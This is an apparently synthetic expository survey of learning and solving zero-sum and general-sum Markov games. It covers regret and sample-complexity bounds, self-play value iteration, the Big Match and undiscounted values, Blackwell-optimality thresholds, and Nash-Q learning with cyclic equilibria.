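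Zhang and colleagues proved that the number of samples an algorithm needs must grow at least in proportion to m + n if it knows the payoffs while it samples, and to mn if it learns them only afterwards, since any cell might turn out to matter. Estimating the whole model therefore wastes samples when the players want to solve a single game with known payoffs, but it is useful when they want to solve many games with the same transitions and different payoffs.

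The difficulty is that nobody knows x and y in advance. Regret, the difference between what the best fixed move would have earned over a series of rounds and what the player did earn, provides a way around this. Suppose two players repeat a matrix game T times, and their average regrets per round are ρ₁ and ρ₂. Let x̄ and ȳ be the averages of the mixtures they used. The best row against ȳ earns at most the players' average payoff plus ρ₁, and the best column against x̄ concedes at least that average minus ρ₂. Subtracting gives

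gap of (x̄, ȳ) ≤ ρ₁ + ρ₂

In an adversarial bandit problem, a player sees only the payoff of the chosen move, and an opponent may set the payoffs. Algorithms for this problem keep the average regret of a player with m moves near √(m/T) after T rounds. Bringing both players' average regrets down to about ε therefore takes a number of rounds proportional to (m + n)/ε², and neither player needs to see the full payoff table.

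In *Minimax-Optimal Multi-Agent RL in Markov Games With a Generative Model*, Li, Chi and colleagues (2022) trace how this idea spread to games with many states. They count samples for games that last a fixed H steps and whose payoffs and transitions may differ from step to step.

| Method | Source of data | Samples, up to logarithms |
|---|---|---|
| Optimistic planning with an estimated model (2021) | Playing the game | H⁴S·mn/ε² |
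| V-learning (2020–2021) | Playing the game | H⁶S·(m+n)/ε² |
| Q-FTRL (2022) | Simulator | H⁴S·(m+n)/ε² |

V-learning runs a bandit algorithm for each player at every state, adding estimated later values to the payoffs. It was the first method whose bound depends on the sum of the players' numbers of moves instead of their product, but that bound is H² times the theoretical minimum, where H is the length of the game. For H = 10, this is a factor of 100, so the bound that uses the product is better unless the players have many moves.

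Li and colleagues' algorithm, Q-FTRL, reaches the minimum. It learns the last step of the game first and works backwards, so the later values are fixed when it learns an earlier step. In each round, it samples every move of each player against a move drawn from the opponent's current mixture, which takes m + n samples per state. It then updates the mixtures with Follow-the-Regularized-Leader, which favours the moves that have done best so far but penalises concentrated mixtures. The bound holds for every ε, but the algorithm requires a simulator.

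### Learning by playing

Without a simulator, the players see a state only if their own moves lead there. They have to explore, and they need to know when they have explored enough. Optimistic algorithms do both by keeping a high estimate Q⁺ and a low estimate Q⁻ of every entry.

Both estimates start from the average observed payoff. The high estimate Q⁺ adds γ times the average of V⁺ over the observed next states, plus a bonus. The low estimate Q⁻ adds γ times the average of V⁻ over the same states and subtracts the same bonus. Here V⁺(s) = val[Q⁺(s,·,·)] and V⁻(s) = val[Q⁻(s,·,·)]. The bonus shrinks like one over the square root of the number of visits and is chosen to exceed the sampling error with high probability. When it does, V⁻ ≤ V* ≤ V⁺ at every state, because val is monotone.

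The distance between the estimates also bounds the Nash gap of a policy pair that the players can compute. Let the maximiser play an optimal mixture of Q⁻ at every state. The low table understates what each pair of moves is worth, so this policy really earns at least V⁻(s) against any opponent. If the minimiser plays an optimal mixture of Q⁺, it concedes at most V⁺(s). Therefore

gap(s) ≤ V⁺(s) − V⁻(s)

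Suppose the players in the running example know the transitions but know only that V*(A) lies between 1 and 1.2. The low table has 3.5 and 1.5 on its diagonal and value 1.050. The high table has 3.6 and 1.6 on its diagonal and value 1.108. The maximiser uses the low table and plays move 1 with probability 0.300, and the minimiser uses the high table and plays it with probability 0.308. The difference between the two values bounds the gap at 0.058, and the true gap is 0.032.

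These cautious policies are poor explorers, since they avoid moves with large bonuses. While learning, the players can do the reverse. The maximiser plays x⁺, an optimal mixture of the high table, and the minimiser plays y⁻, an optimal mixture of the low one. In the high table x⁺ earns at least V⁺(s) against every opponent, including y⁻, and in the low table y⁻ concedes at most V⁻(s) to x⁺. So

V⁺(s) − V⁻(s) ≤ Σ_ab x⁺(a) y⁻(b) [ Q⁺(s,a,b) − Q⁻(s,a,b) ]

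Each bracket is twice the bonus plus γ times the difference between V⁺ and V⁻ at the next state. Applying the inequality again at each later state bounds the gap at the start by the expected total of the bonuses the players meet along the way, apart from a small correction for estimating P. So when the gap is large, the players are about to try moves they know little about. Each such visit shrinks a bonus, so the gap can't stay large for long.

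In a retrospective, Littman recommends R-Max, an early method of this kind, over his own. R-Max assigns the largest possible payoff to rarely visited states, and the number of steps on which it plays poorly has a polynomial bound.

V-learning and several related self-play methods return an awkward kind of policy, a nested mixture of many past policies. *Provable Memory Efficient Self-Play Algorithm for Model-free Reinforcement Learning* (2025) presents a relative of minimax-Q that returns a single policy depending only on the state and the step, from about H⁴S·mn/ε² samples. This bound applies only once the number of samples exceeds S·mn·H¹⁰, which for H = 10 means errors below 0.001 in a game whose total payoff can reach 10. The paper leaves open whether such a method can also reduce the factor mn to m + n.

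A learner with only a fixed record of past play can't explore, so what it can learn depends on what the record covers. A record of two experts playing an equilibrium perfectly isn't enough to identify it, because confirming that neither player can gain by deviating also requires data on what happens when one of them deviates.

### Learning with a prior

*Bayesian Learning in Episodic Zero-Sum Games* (Yueh, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) replaces exploration bonuses with random draws. The players start with a prior distribution over possible games and update it after every episode of H steps. At the start of each episode, each player draws a game from the current distribution, solves it by backward induction and plays the equilibrium policy for that game. Players who are unsure about the true game draw quite different games from one episode to the next, so they explore.

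They assume finitely many states and moves, payoffs between −1 and 1, and players who observe each other's moves. Here regret compares the player's total with the game's value instead of with the best fixed move. The expected regret over K episodes is at most

37HS √( mnKH · log(SmnKH) )

and this holds against an opponent who uses any rule based on the shared history. The regret per episode therefore goes to zero.

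The proof relies on the drawn game and the true game having the same distribution given the history, and so the same value on average. In the drawn game, the player's policy guarantees at least that game's value against any opponent. The player can therefore fall short in real play only because the drawn game differs from the true one at the states and moves that occur, and these differences shrink as data accumulate.

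The constants in the bound are large. Yueh and colleagues ran experiments on a 3×3 grid where one player chases the other, with 81 states, four moves each and H = 10. No policy can lose more than 20 per episode when payoffs lie between −1 and 1, but the bound falls below 20 only after about 12 billion episodes. The player learned much faster in the experiments, and its regret grew ever more slowly over 50 runs. Regret was highest against an opponent who knew the true game and played its equilibrium, and lowest against one who best-responded to the observed frequencies of the player's past moves. The theorem does not cover the opponent who knew the game, because that opponent's moves reveal something about the game that the player's updating ignores.

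When both players drew games this way, regret stayed near zero. An exploitable pair can also achieve that, so the guarantee against an arbitrary opponent is more informative.

### Large games and neural networks

For most board games, a table with one entry per state and pair of moves would be too large, even when the players know the rules. The usual approach is to fit a neural network to the targets that value iteration would produce. This can make learning diverge because it combines an approximate value function, targets computed from the learner's own estimates, and data from a policy other than the one being evaluated.

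Boige, Boumaza and Scherrer (2026), in *The Surprising Effectiveness of Approximate Value Iteration in Self-Play*, tested whether approximate value iteration actually diverges. Their program plays against itself, usually choosing the move that looks best one step ahead and occasionally a random one. For every position it meets, it records the highest value the current network gives to any available move, then trains the network to match the recorded values.

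Boige and colleagues mainly compared their method with their own implementation of AlphaZero, which DeepMind developed for chess, shogi and Go. AlphaZero trains its network on the final results of games and chooses moves with a tree search that evaluates up to several hundred positions. They used Connect Four, which has about 10¹² positions, and Hex on a 7×7 board, which has about 10²². Perfect solvers exist for both games, so the researchers could measure errors in the values exactly instead of relying on matches.

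Approximate value iteration was stable in all 20 training runs on each game, and its values were more accurate than AlphaZero's at every search budget from 32 to 512 simulations. On a scale from −1 (losing every game) to 1 (winning every game), it scored −0.09 in Connect Four and +0.38 in Hex when it looked only one step ahead and AlphaZero used 512 simulations. It needed at most 7 network evaluations per move in Connect Four and 49 in Hex, compared with 512 for AlphaZero.

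In Othello and 9×9 Go, which have no practical perfect solvers, the one-step player lost to MiniZero, another AlphaZero implementation, which searched with 200 simulations. But when Boige and colleagues replaced the values in MiniZero's search with their own, MiniZero played better. Accurate values apparently don't remove the need for search when there are many possible moves.

All these games are deterministic and the players alternate moves, so each backup takes a maximum instead of solving a matrix game, and there is no random next state to average over. Boige and colleagues suggest that alternation may help, because an overestimate for one player becomes an underestimate for the other one move earlier, so errors may partly cancel. They didn't test this explanation, and it wouldn't carry over directly to simultaneous moves.

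When players move simultaneously, the training target must again use the value of a matrix game. The over-relaxed version of Gautam and colleagues does this. Another method is Nash-DQN, which Ding (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning*, develops by combining deep Q-learning with equilibrium computation. Ding also develops a variant that trains an exploiter to find weaknesses in the main player, and applies both methods to two-player video games. Littman had already worried about the computation needed to solve a linear program at every learning step, and suggested that approximate solutions might be enough, since each table changes only slightly between updates.

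### When the real game differs from the training game

A learned policy may face transitions that differ from those in training. Robust Markov games allow for this by assuming the worst transition probabilities for the maximiser within set limits. The table entry becomes the payoff plus γ times the lowest expected V under any permitted distribution. If two lists V and W differ by at most δ, these lowest expectations also differ by at most δ, so the same contraction argument applies.

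In the running example, suppose nature may shift up to a tenth of the transition probability after any pair of moves. After a match it sends play to B with probability 0.1, so the diagonal entries become 3 + 0.45v and 1 + 0.45v. Solving Shapley's equation with these entries gives a value of 1.028 at A, down from 1.070.

Zhou and Wei (2026), in *Toward Online Robust Zero-Sum Markov Games with Function Approximation*, study how to learn this robust solution from play in the unperturbed game, using functions that generalise across states. Their algorithm keeps every candidate function consistent with the data, picks the most optimistic one and solves its matrix games. In a small share of episodes, one player switches to a best response, which provides data on deviations that would never occur under the main policies.

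They prove that the total regret over K episodes grows roughly as √K, so the average goes to zero, but the conditions are demanding:

- Applying the robust operator to any candidate function gives another function in the candidate class.
- The learner can estimate nature's worst choice from ordinary data.
- Training visits every situation that worst-case play can reach, and visits it often enough.
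- The matrix games are solved almost exactly.

For one class of linear models, more concrete conditions replace the general ones. If the data on deviations come only from the best-response episodes, the rate for this class worsens to about K^(2/3).

Even then, small regret doesn't certify a Nash equilibrium, as Zhou and Wei state. Their regret is the robust value minus what the two learned policies earn against each other, and it can be small even when a policy is exploitable.

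The experiments are small. Over ten paired runs on a linear game, one setting of the algorithm had an average return of 0.239, compared with 0.230 for a version that ignored uncertainty about the transitions. The improvement in a second setting could be chance. Removing the best-response episodes raised the return to 0.288, but it also raised an approximate measure of the gap from 0.007 to 0.064, with wide variation between runs.

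## What happens when the future is not discounted?

The proof of Shapley's theorem uses γ < 1 twice, first to show that T is a contraction and then to show that the settlement γ^n V*(s_n) shrinks to zero as n grows, so that continued play can replace it. Both steps fail at γ = 1. Two lists of values that differ by a constant c at every state stay c apart after any number of sweeps, and TV = V can have infinitely many solutions or none, as in the one-state games of the second section.

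In the running example at γ = 1, V(A) = √3 + c and V(B) = c satisfy TV = V for every constant c. The payoff in B is always zero, so we set V(B) = 0, and V(A) = √3 ≈ 1.732 is then the value of the expected total payoff. This works because either player can ensure that play eventually reaches B. If payoffs can accumulate forever, the total may be infinite, and we need another way to score the game.

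### Long-run averages

In 1957, Dean Gillette proposed evaluating an endless game by its average payoff per step. The average over the first n steps may keep oscillating as n grows, so *New algorithms for solving stochastic games* (Oliu-Barton, 2019) uses the lim inf, the lowest level to which the averages keep returning. The average ignores anything that happens only finitely often. In the running example, the value from A is 0 under the average payoff, although it is 1.732 under the total payoff.

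A discounted total becomes a weighted average too if we multiply it by λ = 1−γ, the rescaling mentioned in the first section. Most of the weight falls on roughly the first 1/λ steps. Write v_λ(s) = λV*(s) for the value on this scale. Shapley's equation becomes

v_λ(s) = val[ λ r(s,a,b) + (1−λ) Σ_s′ P(s′|s,a,b) v_λ(s′) ]

As λ shrinks to zero, the values of the discounted games converge to the value of the undiscounted game, but the limit of their optimal policies can be useless there.

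### Games that pay only at the end

Hugh Everett's recursive games, also from 1957, show the problem in a mild form. A recursive game has no payoff until it ends, and the payoff is 0 if it never ends. These games fit the average criterion if the final payoff repeats forever. Lu and colleagues do this for games in which the maximiser wants to reach a target. The payoff is 1 at every step in the target and 0 elsewhere, so the average is 1 if play reaches the target and 0 otherwise.

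Renault gives a small example that we can tell as a story. The maximiser hides behind a wall and wants to get home, and the minimiser has one snowball. If the maximiser runs while the minimiser throws, the maximiser loses. Running while the minimiser waits wins, and so does hiding while the minimiser throws, because the snowball is gone. If one hides and the other waits, they play again. The table at the wall is

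| | Minimiser waits | Minimiser throws |
|---|---|---|
| Maximiser hides | (1−λ)v | 1 |
| Maximiser runs | 1 | 0 |

The matrix game's value is 1/(2 − (1−λ)v). Setting this equal to v gives v_λ = 1/(1+√λ), and the maximiser runs with probability √λ/(1+√λ). At λ = 0.01 the value is 0.909 and the maximiser runs 9.1% of the time. At λ = 0.0001 the value is 0.990 and the maximiser runs 1% of the time.

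As the discount factor tends to 1, the value tends to 1 and the probability of running tends to 0. But a maximiser who never runs is guaranteed nothing, because the minimiser can wait forever. Solving the table with the correct limit value v = 1 also leads to never running, since hiding then earns 1 in both columns. If the minimiser always waits, the maximiser's expected account, from the proof of Shapley's theorem, stays at 1 forever, but it consists entirely of a settlement the maximiser never receives.

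No policy guarantees the maximiser a payoff of 1 here, but stationary policies come as close as we like. A maximiser who runs with probability 1/100 at every step wins at least 99% of the time, whether the minimiser throws at some point or never does. Everett proved the general result that every recursive game has a value and that, for any ε > 0, each player has a stationary policy that guarantees the value to within ε.

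### The Big Match

Gillette's own example, the Big Match, is harder. The maximiser may stop the game at any step, and the payoff from stopping depends on whether the minimiser simultaneously chooses L or R.

| | Minimiser plays L | Minimiser plays R |
|---|---|---|
| Maximiser stops | pays 1 now and forever | pays 0 now and forever |
| Maximiser continues | pays 0, play again | pays 1, play again |

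The maximiser wants to stop on an L and continue through the Rs. With discounting, the auxiliary matrix game is

| | L | R |
|---|---|---|
| Stop | 1 | 0 |
| Continue | (1−λ)v | λ + (1−λ)v |

Let the maximiser stop with probability x. The expected payoff is x + (1−x)(1−λ)v against L and (1−x)(λ + (1−λ)v) against R. These are equal when x = λ(1−x), so

x = λ/(1+λ)

Substituting this into the payoff against R gives v = (λ + (1−λ)v)/(1+λ), so v = 1/2. The minimiser's optimal mixture plays each action with probability 1/2, which gives the maximiser 1/2 for stopping and λ/2 + (1−λ)/2 = 1/2 for continuing. The value is 1/2 for every λ, so its limit as λ → 0 is also 1/2.

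The minimiser can keep tossing the coin in the undiscounted game, and the expected payoff at every step is then 1/2 whatever the maximiser does. The maximiser's discounted strategy fails, however, because its stopping probability λ/(1+λ) falls to 0 with λ, and a maximiser who never stops gets 0 against a minimiser who always plays L. Stopping with any fixed positive probability fails against a minimiser who always plays R, because the maximiser is certain to stop eventually and the payoff is 0 from then on. At λ = 0.01, for example, the maximiser stops after about 100 steps on average. That is reasonable if the game matters for about 100 steps, but against this minimiser it yields an average of about 0.01 over 10,000 steps.

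Every stationary policy therefore guarantees exactly 0. Letting the stopping probability x_t depend on the step number doesn't help. If the x_t sum to infinity, the maximiser is sure to stop against a minimiser who always plays R. If their sum is finite, the minimiser plays R until the remaining probability of stopping is negligible, then switches to L.

This trick needs a minimiser who changes behaviour over time. If the minimiser must play L with the same probability q at every step, the maximiser can toss a coin once, before the game, and either stop immediately or never stop. The average payoff is then q/2 + (1−q)/2 = 1/2. *Playing against a stationary opponent* (2025) studies this restricted problem. It shows that in a version of the Big Match with one more move for the minimiser, no policy based only on the state and the step number stays near the value for all small λ, but a policy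 with two memory states does.

### Keeping score

David Blackwell and Thomas Ferguson solved the Big Match in 1968 with a policy that remembers how the minimiser has played. Let m be the number of Rs so far minus the number of Ls, and choose a whole number M. At each step the maximiser stops with probability

1/(m + M + 1)²

With M = 9, the stopping probability is 1/100 at the start. It falls to 1/400 when the minimiser has played R ten more times than L, and rises to 1/25 when L leads by five and to 1 when L leads by nine. After many Rs, the maximiser has been collecting payoffs and has little reason to stop. After many Ls, the maximiser has earned little, but the minimiser has been risking a stop on L, which makes stopping attractive.

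Renault proves that against any opponent, the expected average over the first T steps is at least

M/(2(M+1)) − M/(2T)

With M = 99 and T = 10,000 this is 0.490. The proof first values an unfinished game at 1/2 and a finished one at its final payoff, 0 or 1, and shows by induction that the expected worth after any number of steps is at least M/(2(M+1)). Suppose this holds for one step fewer, for every M. If the minimiser's first move is L, the maximiser stops and gets 1 with probability 1/(M+1)², and otherwise continues as if M were one smaller. The expected worth is then at least

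1/(M+1)² + (1 − 1/(M+1)²) · (M−1)/(2M) = M/(2(M+1))

If the first move is R, stopping yields 0 and continuing is like having M one larger, which gives

(1 − 1/(M+1)²) · (M+1)/(2(M+2)) = M/(2(M+1))

Both moves give the same bound, which explains the square in the stopping rule. We still have to compare these worths with real payoffs. The maximiser is sure to stop by the time m reaches −M, so as long as play continues, the Rs are at most M behind the Ls. The maximiser has therefore earned at least half a point per step, minus a total of M/2, which gives the last term of the bound.

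The guarantee covers only averages that start from the first step. Suppose the minimiser plays R 10,000 times and then L 1,000 times. With M = 9, the maximiser is by then so far ahead that the probability of stopping during the Ls is about one in 100,000, so the average over those last 1,000 steps is almost 0. *General limit value in zero-sum stochastic games* (2014) shows that no policy of the maximiser is nearly optimal over every long stretch of play, wherever the stretch begins. *The Big Match under translation-invariant charges* (2026) extends this to more abstract averages, which give a set of steps the same weight when it is shifted in time. For any policy of the maximiser, some such average and some fixed sequence of Ls and Rs bring the payoff as close to 0 as we like.

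### The general theorems

Truman Bewley and Elon Kohlberg proved in 1976 that v_λ(s) converges as λ falls to 0 in every finite game. The optimal mixtures and values for all λ are the solutions of finitely many polynomial inequalities, which require that x earns at least v against every column and y concedes at most v to every row. A theorem of Alfred Tarski and Abraham Seidenberg lets us eliminate the mixtures, leaving polynomial conditions on λ and v_λ alone, so near λ = 0 each v_λ(s) is a power series in λ^(1/k) for some whole number k. In the snowball game k = 2, since 1/(1+√λ) = 1 − √λ + λ − ⋯. The average values of games with a known number of steps converge to the same limit as that number grows.

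In the early 1980s Jean-François Mertens and Abraham Neyman proved that players in every finite zero-sum Markov game can play near-optimally without knowing the exact λ or length of the game. For every ε > 0, each player has a single policy that guarantees the limit value to within ε for all small enough λ and all long enough games. The limit is therefore the value of the undiscounted game.

Their policy keeps score, as Blackwell and Ferguson's does. Suppose payoffs lie between 0 and 1. At each step the maximiser plays an optimal mixture for some λ-discounted game and then updates a score d:

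1. Add the payoff just received and subtract v_λ at the new state.
2. Add a small allowance, 4ε, and if the result is below the starting score, reset it to the starting score.
3. Choose the next λ from the new score by a fixed rule that gives a smaller λ for a higher score.

After good payoffs the maximiser becomes more patient, and after bad ones less so. To see why this works, write s for the current state and s′ for the next one. By Shapley's theorem, optimal play for λ satisfies

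E[v_λ(s′) − v_λ(s)] ≥ λ E[v_λ(s′) − r]

If the payoff r falls short of the value, the next state's value tends to be higher by λ times the shortfall. Values can't exceed 1, so shortfalls can't go on forever, and because λ is larger after a bad run, the values then rise faster to compensate. Changing λ also changes v_λ, but the series of Bewley and Kohlberg implies that this change is less than ελ per step. In Renault's version of the proof, the expected number of steps at the starting score is at most 1/(ελ₁), where λ₁ is the initial λ, and the long-run average payoff is within 8ε of the value.

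In the Big Match, v_λ is 1/2 for every λ, and the rule can be as simple as λ = 1/d². The maximiser then stops with probability λ/(1+λ) = 1/(d²+1), which is nearly Blackwell and Ferguson's formula with d in place of m + M + 1.

The player has to see how the game has gone. In the Big Match, a maximiser who never saw the minimiser's moves or the payoffs could base the stopping probability only on the step number, and would be guaranteed nothing. In discounted games, players don't need the history, because the optimal policies are stationary.

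### A formula for the value

These theorems prove that the value exists but do not describe it explicitly. Attia and Oliu-Barton (2019) gave an explicit description in *A formula for the value of a stochastic game*. They replaced the linked games of Shapley's equation with a single matrix game for each starting state. The rows and columns of the matrix are the players' deterministic stationary policies.

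Filling the table with the totals that these policies produce can give the wrong value. In the running example at γ = 1/2, matching on 1 forever is worth 6, matching on 2 forever is worth 2, and mismatching is worth 0. That table has value 12/8 = 1.5, whereas the true value is 1.07. The cause is the nonlinearity described in the first section. A total is a ratio of two determinants, and a mixture of policies averages the numerator and denominator separately.

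The remedy is to subtract a guess z from each total and multiply by the bottom determinant, w = det(I − γP), where P is the transition matrix under the two policies. In the example w is 1/4 for a match and 1/2 for a mismatch, so the table is

| | Minimiser always plays 1 | Minimiser always plays 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Maximiser always plays 1 | (6−z)/4 | −z/2 |
| Maximiser always plays 2 | −z/2 | (2−z)/4 |

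Attia and Oliu-Barton prove that the value of such a table falls strictly as z rises and is zero exactly when z is the value of the discounted game. Here, a value of zero requires (6−z)(2−z)/16 = z²/4, which simplifies to 3z² + 8z − 12 = 0, the same equation as before.

For the undiscounted game, they use normalised payoffs, divide the value of the table by λ^n, where n is the number of states, and let λ go to 0. The resulting function of z changes sign at the value. In the Big Match, n is 3, since the two final outcomes count as states. The weight w is λ² if the maximiser stops and λ³ if the maximiser continues, which gives the table

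| | L | R |
|---|---|---|
| Stop | λ²(1−z) | −λ²z |
| Continue | −λ³z | λ³(1−z) |

Its value is λ³(1−2z)/(1+λ). Dividing by λ³ and letting λ go to 0 leaves 1 − 2z, which changes sign at z = 1/2.

We can find the value of any game this way by a binary search over z, but with 20 states and two moves in each, the table has about a million rows. Oliu-Barton shows that the running time is polynomial in the number of deterministic stationary policies, and gives a λ small enough to approximate the limit. For ten states, two moves per player in each, and payoffs and probabilities that are all 0 or 1, the bound for an error below 0.01 is λ = 2^(−727,040). This is a worst-case bound, and a small λ is unnecessary in the Big Match, but in some games even a λ with 2^(n/2) binary digits is too large.

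### Turn-based games: a large enough γ is enough

In a turn-based game, where only one player has a choice at each state, the problem with limits of policies does not arise. Deterministic policies suffice, there are finitely many of them, and the discounted total of each pair is a ratio of polynomials in γ. Any two such ratios are either identical or equal at only finitely many values of γ, so the ranking of the policies stops changing once γ is close enough to 1. A pair that is optimal for every γ close enough to 1 is called Blackwell optimal, and it is also optimal for the long-run average. Blackwell proved in 1962 that a single player always has such a policy, and Thomas Liggett and Steven Lippman extended this to turn-based games in 1969. The Big Match has no such pair because the optimal stopping probability is different for every γ.

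Suppose a player can take 3 now and nothing afterwards, or 1 at every step. With discount factor γ, the steady income is worth 1/(1−γ), which exceeds 3 when γ > 2/3. The steady income also has the higher long-run average reward, 1 instead of 0, so the discounted-optimal choice maximizes the average when γ is above this Blackwell threshold but not when it is below.

The Blackwell criterion is stricter than the average criterion because it also separates policies with equal averages. A one-time bonus of 5 at the start doesn't change a policy's average reward, but it raises its discounted value at every γ. The threshold on γ can therefore be lower when only average optimality is required.

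If we know a bound on the threshold, we can solve an average-payoff game by solving one discounted game. Gaubert, Grand-Clément and Katz (2025), in *Thresholds for sensitive optimality and Blackwell optimality in stochastic games*, bounded it in terms of the number of states n, the largest payoff W, when payoffs are whole numbers, and the common denominator M of the transition probabilities. For deterministic games, where M = 1, every γ above

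1 − 1/(24W · C(2n, n))

is enough, where C(2n, n) is the number of ways to choose n things out of 2n. Their proof treats the threshold as a root of a polynomial with whole-number coefficients and uses results from number theory on how close such a root can come to 1. When W stays fixed and n is large, two other methods give better bounds for deterministic games, with 1/(1−γ) growing roughly like e^(√n log n) instead of e^n.

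In *Sharper bounds on the thresholds for sensitive and Blackwell optimality* (October 2026), Allamigeon, Gaubert and colleagues improved these bounds by comparing only policies that differ at a single state, which leads to polynomials with smaller coefficients. They also repaired one of the 2025 arguments, which relied on a published theorem that omitted a necessary condition. The table shows approximately how large 1/(1−γ) has to be in a game with ten states and payoffs of −1, 0 or 1.

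| Kind of game and criterion | Gaubert and colleagues | Allamigeon and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Deterministic, average payoff | 27,000 | 660 |
| Deterministic, Blackwell | 4.4 million | 1,850 |
| Fair coin flips, Blackwell | 5 × 10¹⁵ | 950,000 |

For the first row, Uri Zwick and Mike Paterson had already proved a bound of 8Wn³, or 8,000, in 1996.

Some games need a γ extremely close to 1. Allamigeon and colleagues construct one that resembles the earlier game of tossing 50 heads in a row, except that the player must buy a ticket. With the signs switched so that the player maximises, a ticket costs 1, and n−1 heads in a row lead to a state that pays 1 forever. After any tails the player can buy again or give up. Buying until the heads come up has an average payoff of 1 and giving up has an average payoff of 0, but in the discounted game buying is better only when 1/(1−γ) exceeds roughly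 2^(n−1). This threshold is about 500 for ten states, compared with the upper bound of 950,000, and about 5 × 10¹⁴ for 50 states. Lu and colleagues recall that the required γ can be exponentially close to 1 even with one player and a single chance position.

Gaubert and colleagues therefore pointed out in 2025 that their bounds gave no polynomial-time algorithm. The running time of the fixed-point search from November 2026, however, depends on the number of binary digits in 1−γ. That number is about 20 for the coin-flip games in the table, and it grows only in proportion to n log M + log W.

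## Does the method survive general-sum payoffs or hidden information?

Shapley's proof assumes that one player's gain is the other's loss and that both players see the current state. If we drop either assumption, one number per state is no longer enough to summarize the rest of the game.

### Several equilibria with different values

When payoffs don't sum to zero, each player has a separate payoff table. Suppose two players each pick 1 or 2, and both receive 1 if they match and 0 if they don't. Both playing 1 is an equilibrium, and so is both playing 2, and each gives both players a payoff of 1. Both tossing a fair coin is also an equilibrium, but it gives each player only 1/2 on average. Because the equilibria have different payoffs, this game has no val. The equilibria also aren't interchangeable, because if one player plays 1 from the first and the other plays 2 from the second, they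 don't match and both get 0.

Now suppose Player 1 can either take 0.6 and stop or move on to this game, with γ = 3/4. Moving on is worth 0.75 or 0.375, depending on which equilibrium the players will use there, so the payoffs and transitions don't determine whether Player 1 should stop.

Even if an algorithm fixes a rule for choosing among equilibria, such as taking the one with the highest total payoff, a tiny change in V can change the result a lot. Suppose only Player 2 has a choice. One move gives Player 1 a payoff of 3 and Player 2 a payoff of 1, and the other gives them 0 and 1.01. Player 2 takes the second move, so Player 1 gets 0. If we lower 1.01 to 0.99, Player 2 switches and Player 1 gets 3. The inequality for tables that the contraction argument relies on therefore fails. This can't happen in a zero-sum game, because a choice that barely matters to one player barely matters to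 the other.

### Nash-Q learning

Hu and Wellman (2003), in *Nash Q-Learning for General-Sum Stochastic Games*, extended minimax-Q to general payoffs. Each learner keeps a table of estimates for every player, because predicting the others' moves requires knowing what they want. After each step, the learner updates every player i's table by the minimax-Q rule, with an equilibrium payoff in place of val:

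Q_i(s,a,b) ← (1−α) Q_i(s,a,b) + α ( r_i + γ Nash_i[s′] )

Here r_i is player i's payoff, and Nash_i[s′] is what player i gets in an equilibrium of the matrix game that the current estimates define at s′.

Hu and Wellman's convergence proof requires strong conditions on the matrix games that arise during learning. Either every game has a global optimum, a pair of strategies that gives each player the highest payoff in their table, or every game has a saddle point, an equilibrium in which neither player loses if the opponent deviates. The learners must also always use the payoffs of that kind of equilibrium. All global optima of a game have the same payoffs, and so do all its saddle points, so each condition restores a unique value.

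Zero-sum games always have saddle points. The matching game has both global optima, which pay 1, and a saddle point, where both players toss a coin, which pays 1/2. If we change the payoffs so that matching on 1 pays 2 to Player 1 and 1 to Player 2, and matching on 2 pays the reverse, the game has neither a global optimum nor a saddle point. We generally can't check the conditions in advance, because they also apply to the estimates made during learning.

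The conditions are sufficient but not necessary. Hu and Wellman tested the algorithm on two grid games in which the estimates violated them. Learning always converged in the first game, which has only one set of equilibrium Q-values, but sometimes failed in the second, which has three.

*Correlated Q-Learning* (Greenwald, Hall and Zinkevich, 2005) replaced the Nash equilibrium with a correlated equilibrium, in which a device draws a pair of moves and tells each player only their own, and neither player gains by playing a different move. Linear programming finds such an equilibrium easily. Several variants of the method learned equilibria in grid games, but the convergence proofs cover only zero-sum games and games where all players receive the same payoff.

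### A turn-based game that requires randomising

In a zero-sum turn-based game, neither player needs to randomise. Zinkevich, Greenwald and Littman (2005), in *Cyclic Equilibria in Markov Games*, showed that this is not always true with general-sum payoffs. Their game has two states and γ = 3/4. Player 1 chooses the action in state 1 and Player 2 chooses it in state 2. The first number in each cell is Player 1's payoff.

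| | Keep | Send |
|---|---|---|
| State 1 (Player 1 chooses) | 1 and 0, stay in state 1 | 0 and 3, move to state 2 |
| State 2 (Player 2 chooses) | 3 and 1, stay in state 2 | 0 and 0, move to state 1 |

No pair of deterministic stationary policies is an equilibrium:

- If Player 1 always sends, Player 2 earns 5.14 from state 2 by sending and 4 by keeping, so Player 2 sends.
- If Player 2 always sends, Player 1 earns 4 from state 1 by keeping and 0 by sending, so Player 1 keeps.
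- If Player 1 always keeps, Player 2 earns 4 by keeping and 0 by sending, so Player 2 keeps.
- If Player 2 always keeps, Player 1 earns 9 by sending and 4 by keeping, so Player 1 sends.

In a stationary equilibrium, both players must therefore randomise, which they do only if they are indifferent. Keeping forever is worth 4 to Player 1, so sending must also be worth 4, which requires state 2 to be worth 4/γ = 16/3 to Player 1. If Player 2 sends with probability q, state 2 is worth

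3q + 7(1−q) = 7 − 4q

to Player 1, because sending moves play to a state worth 4 and keeping pays 3 and continues in a state worth 16/3. Hence q = 5/12. The same calculation for Player 2 shows that Player 1 sends with probability 2/3. Each player's mixture depends only on what makes the opponent indifferent.

This makes the state-action values useless for finding the mixture. In equilibrium, keeping and sending are both worth 4 to the player who chooses, so any mixture looks optimal to that player. If Player 1's payoff for sending in state 1 rises from 0 to 1/4, and Player 1's payoff when Player 2 keeps rises from 3 to 13/4, then Player 1 is indifferent when state 2 is worth 5. So 7 − 4q = 5, and Player 2 sends with probability 1/2. Every state-action value of both players is the same as before. An algorithm given only these values can't determine whether Player 2 should send with probability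 5/12 or 1/2.

Zinkevich and colleagues prove that every game of this type has such a twin. They note that also storing the state values might solve the problem, since state 2 is worth 16/3 to Player 1 in one game and 5 in the other, but they knew of no algorithm that used both.

### Value iteration that cycles

Value iteration still runs on this game, because only one player chooses at each state. Starting from zero, the greedy moves repeat every five sweeps from the second sweep on:

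| Sweep | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Player 1 | send | send | keep | keep | keep |
| Player 2 | keep | send | send | keep | keep |

The values never approach those of the stationary equilibrium. Zinkevich and colleagues proved this for a whole class of rules for choosing equilibria.

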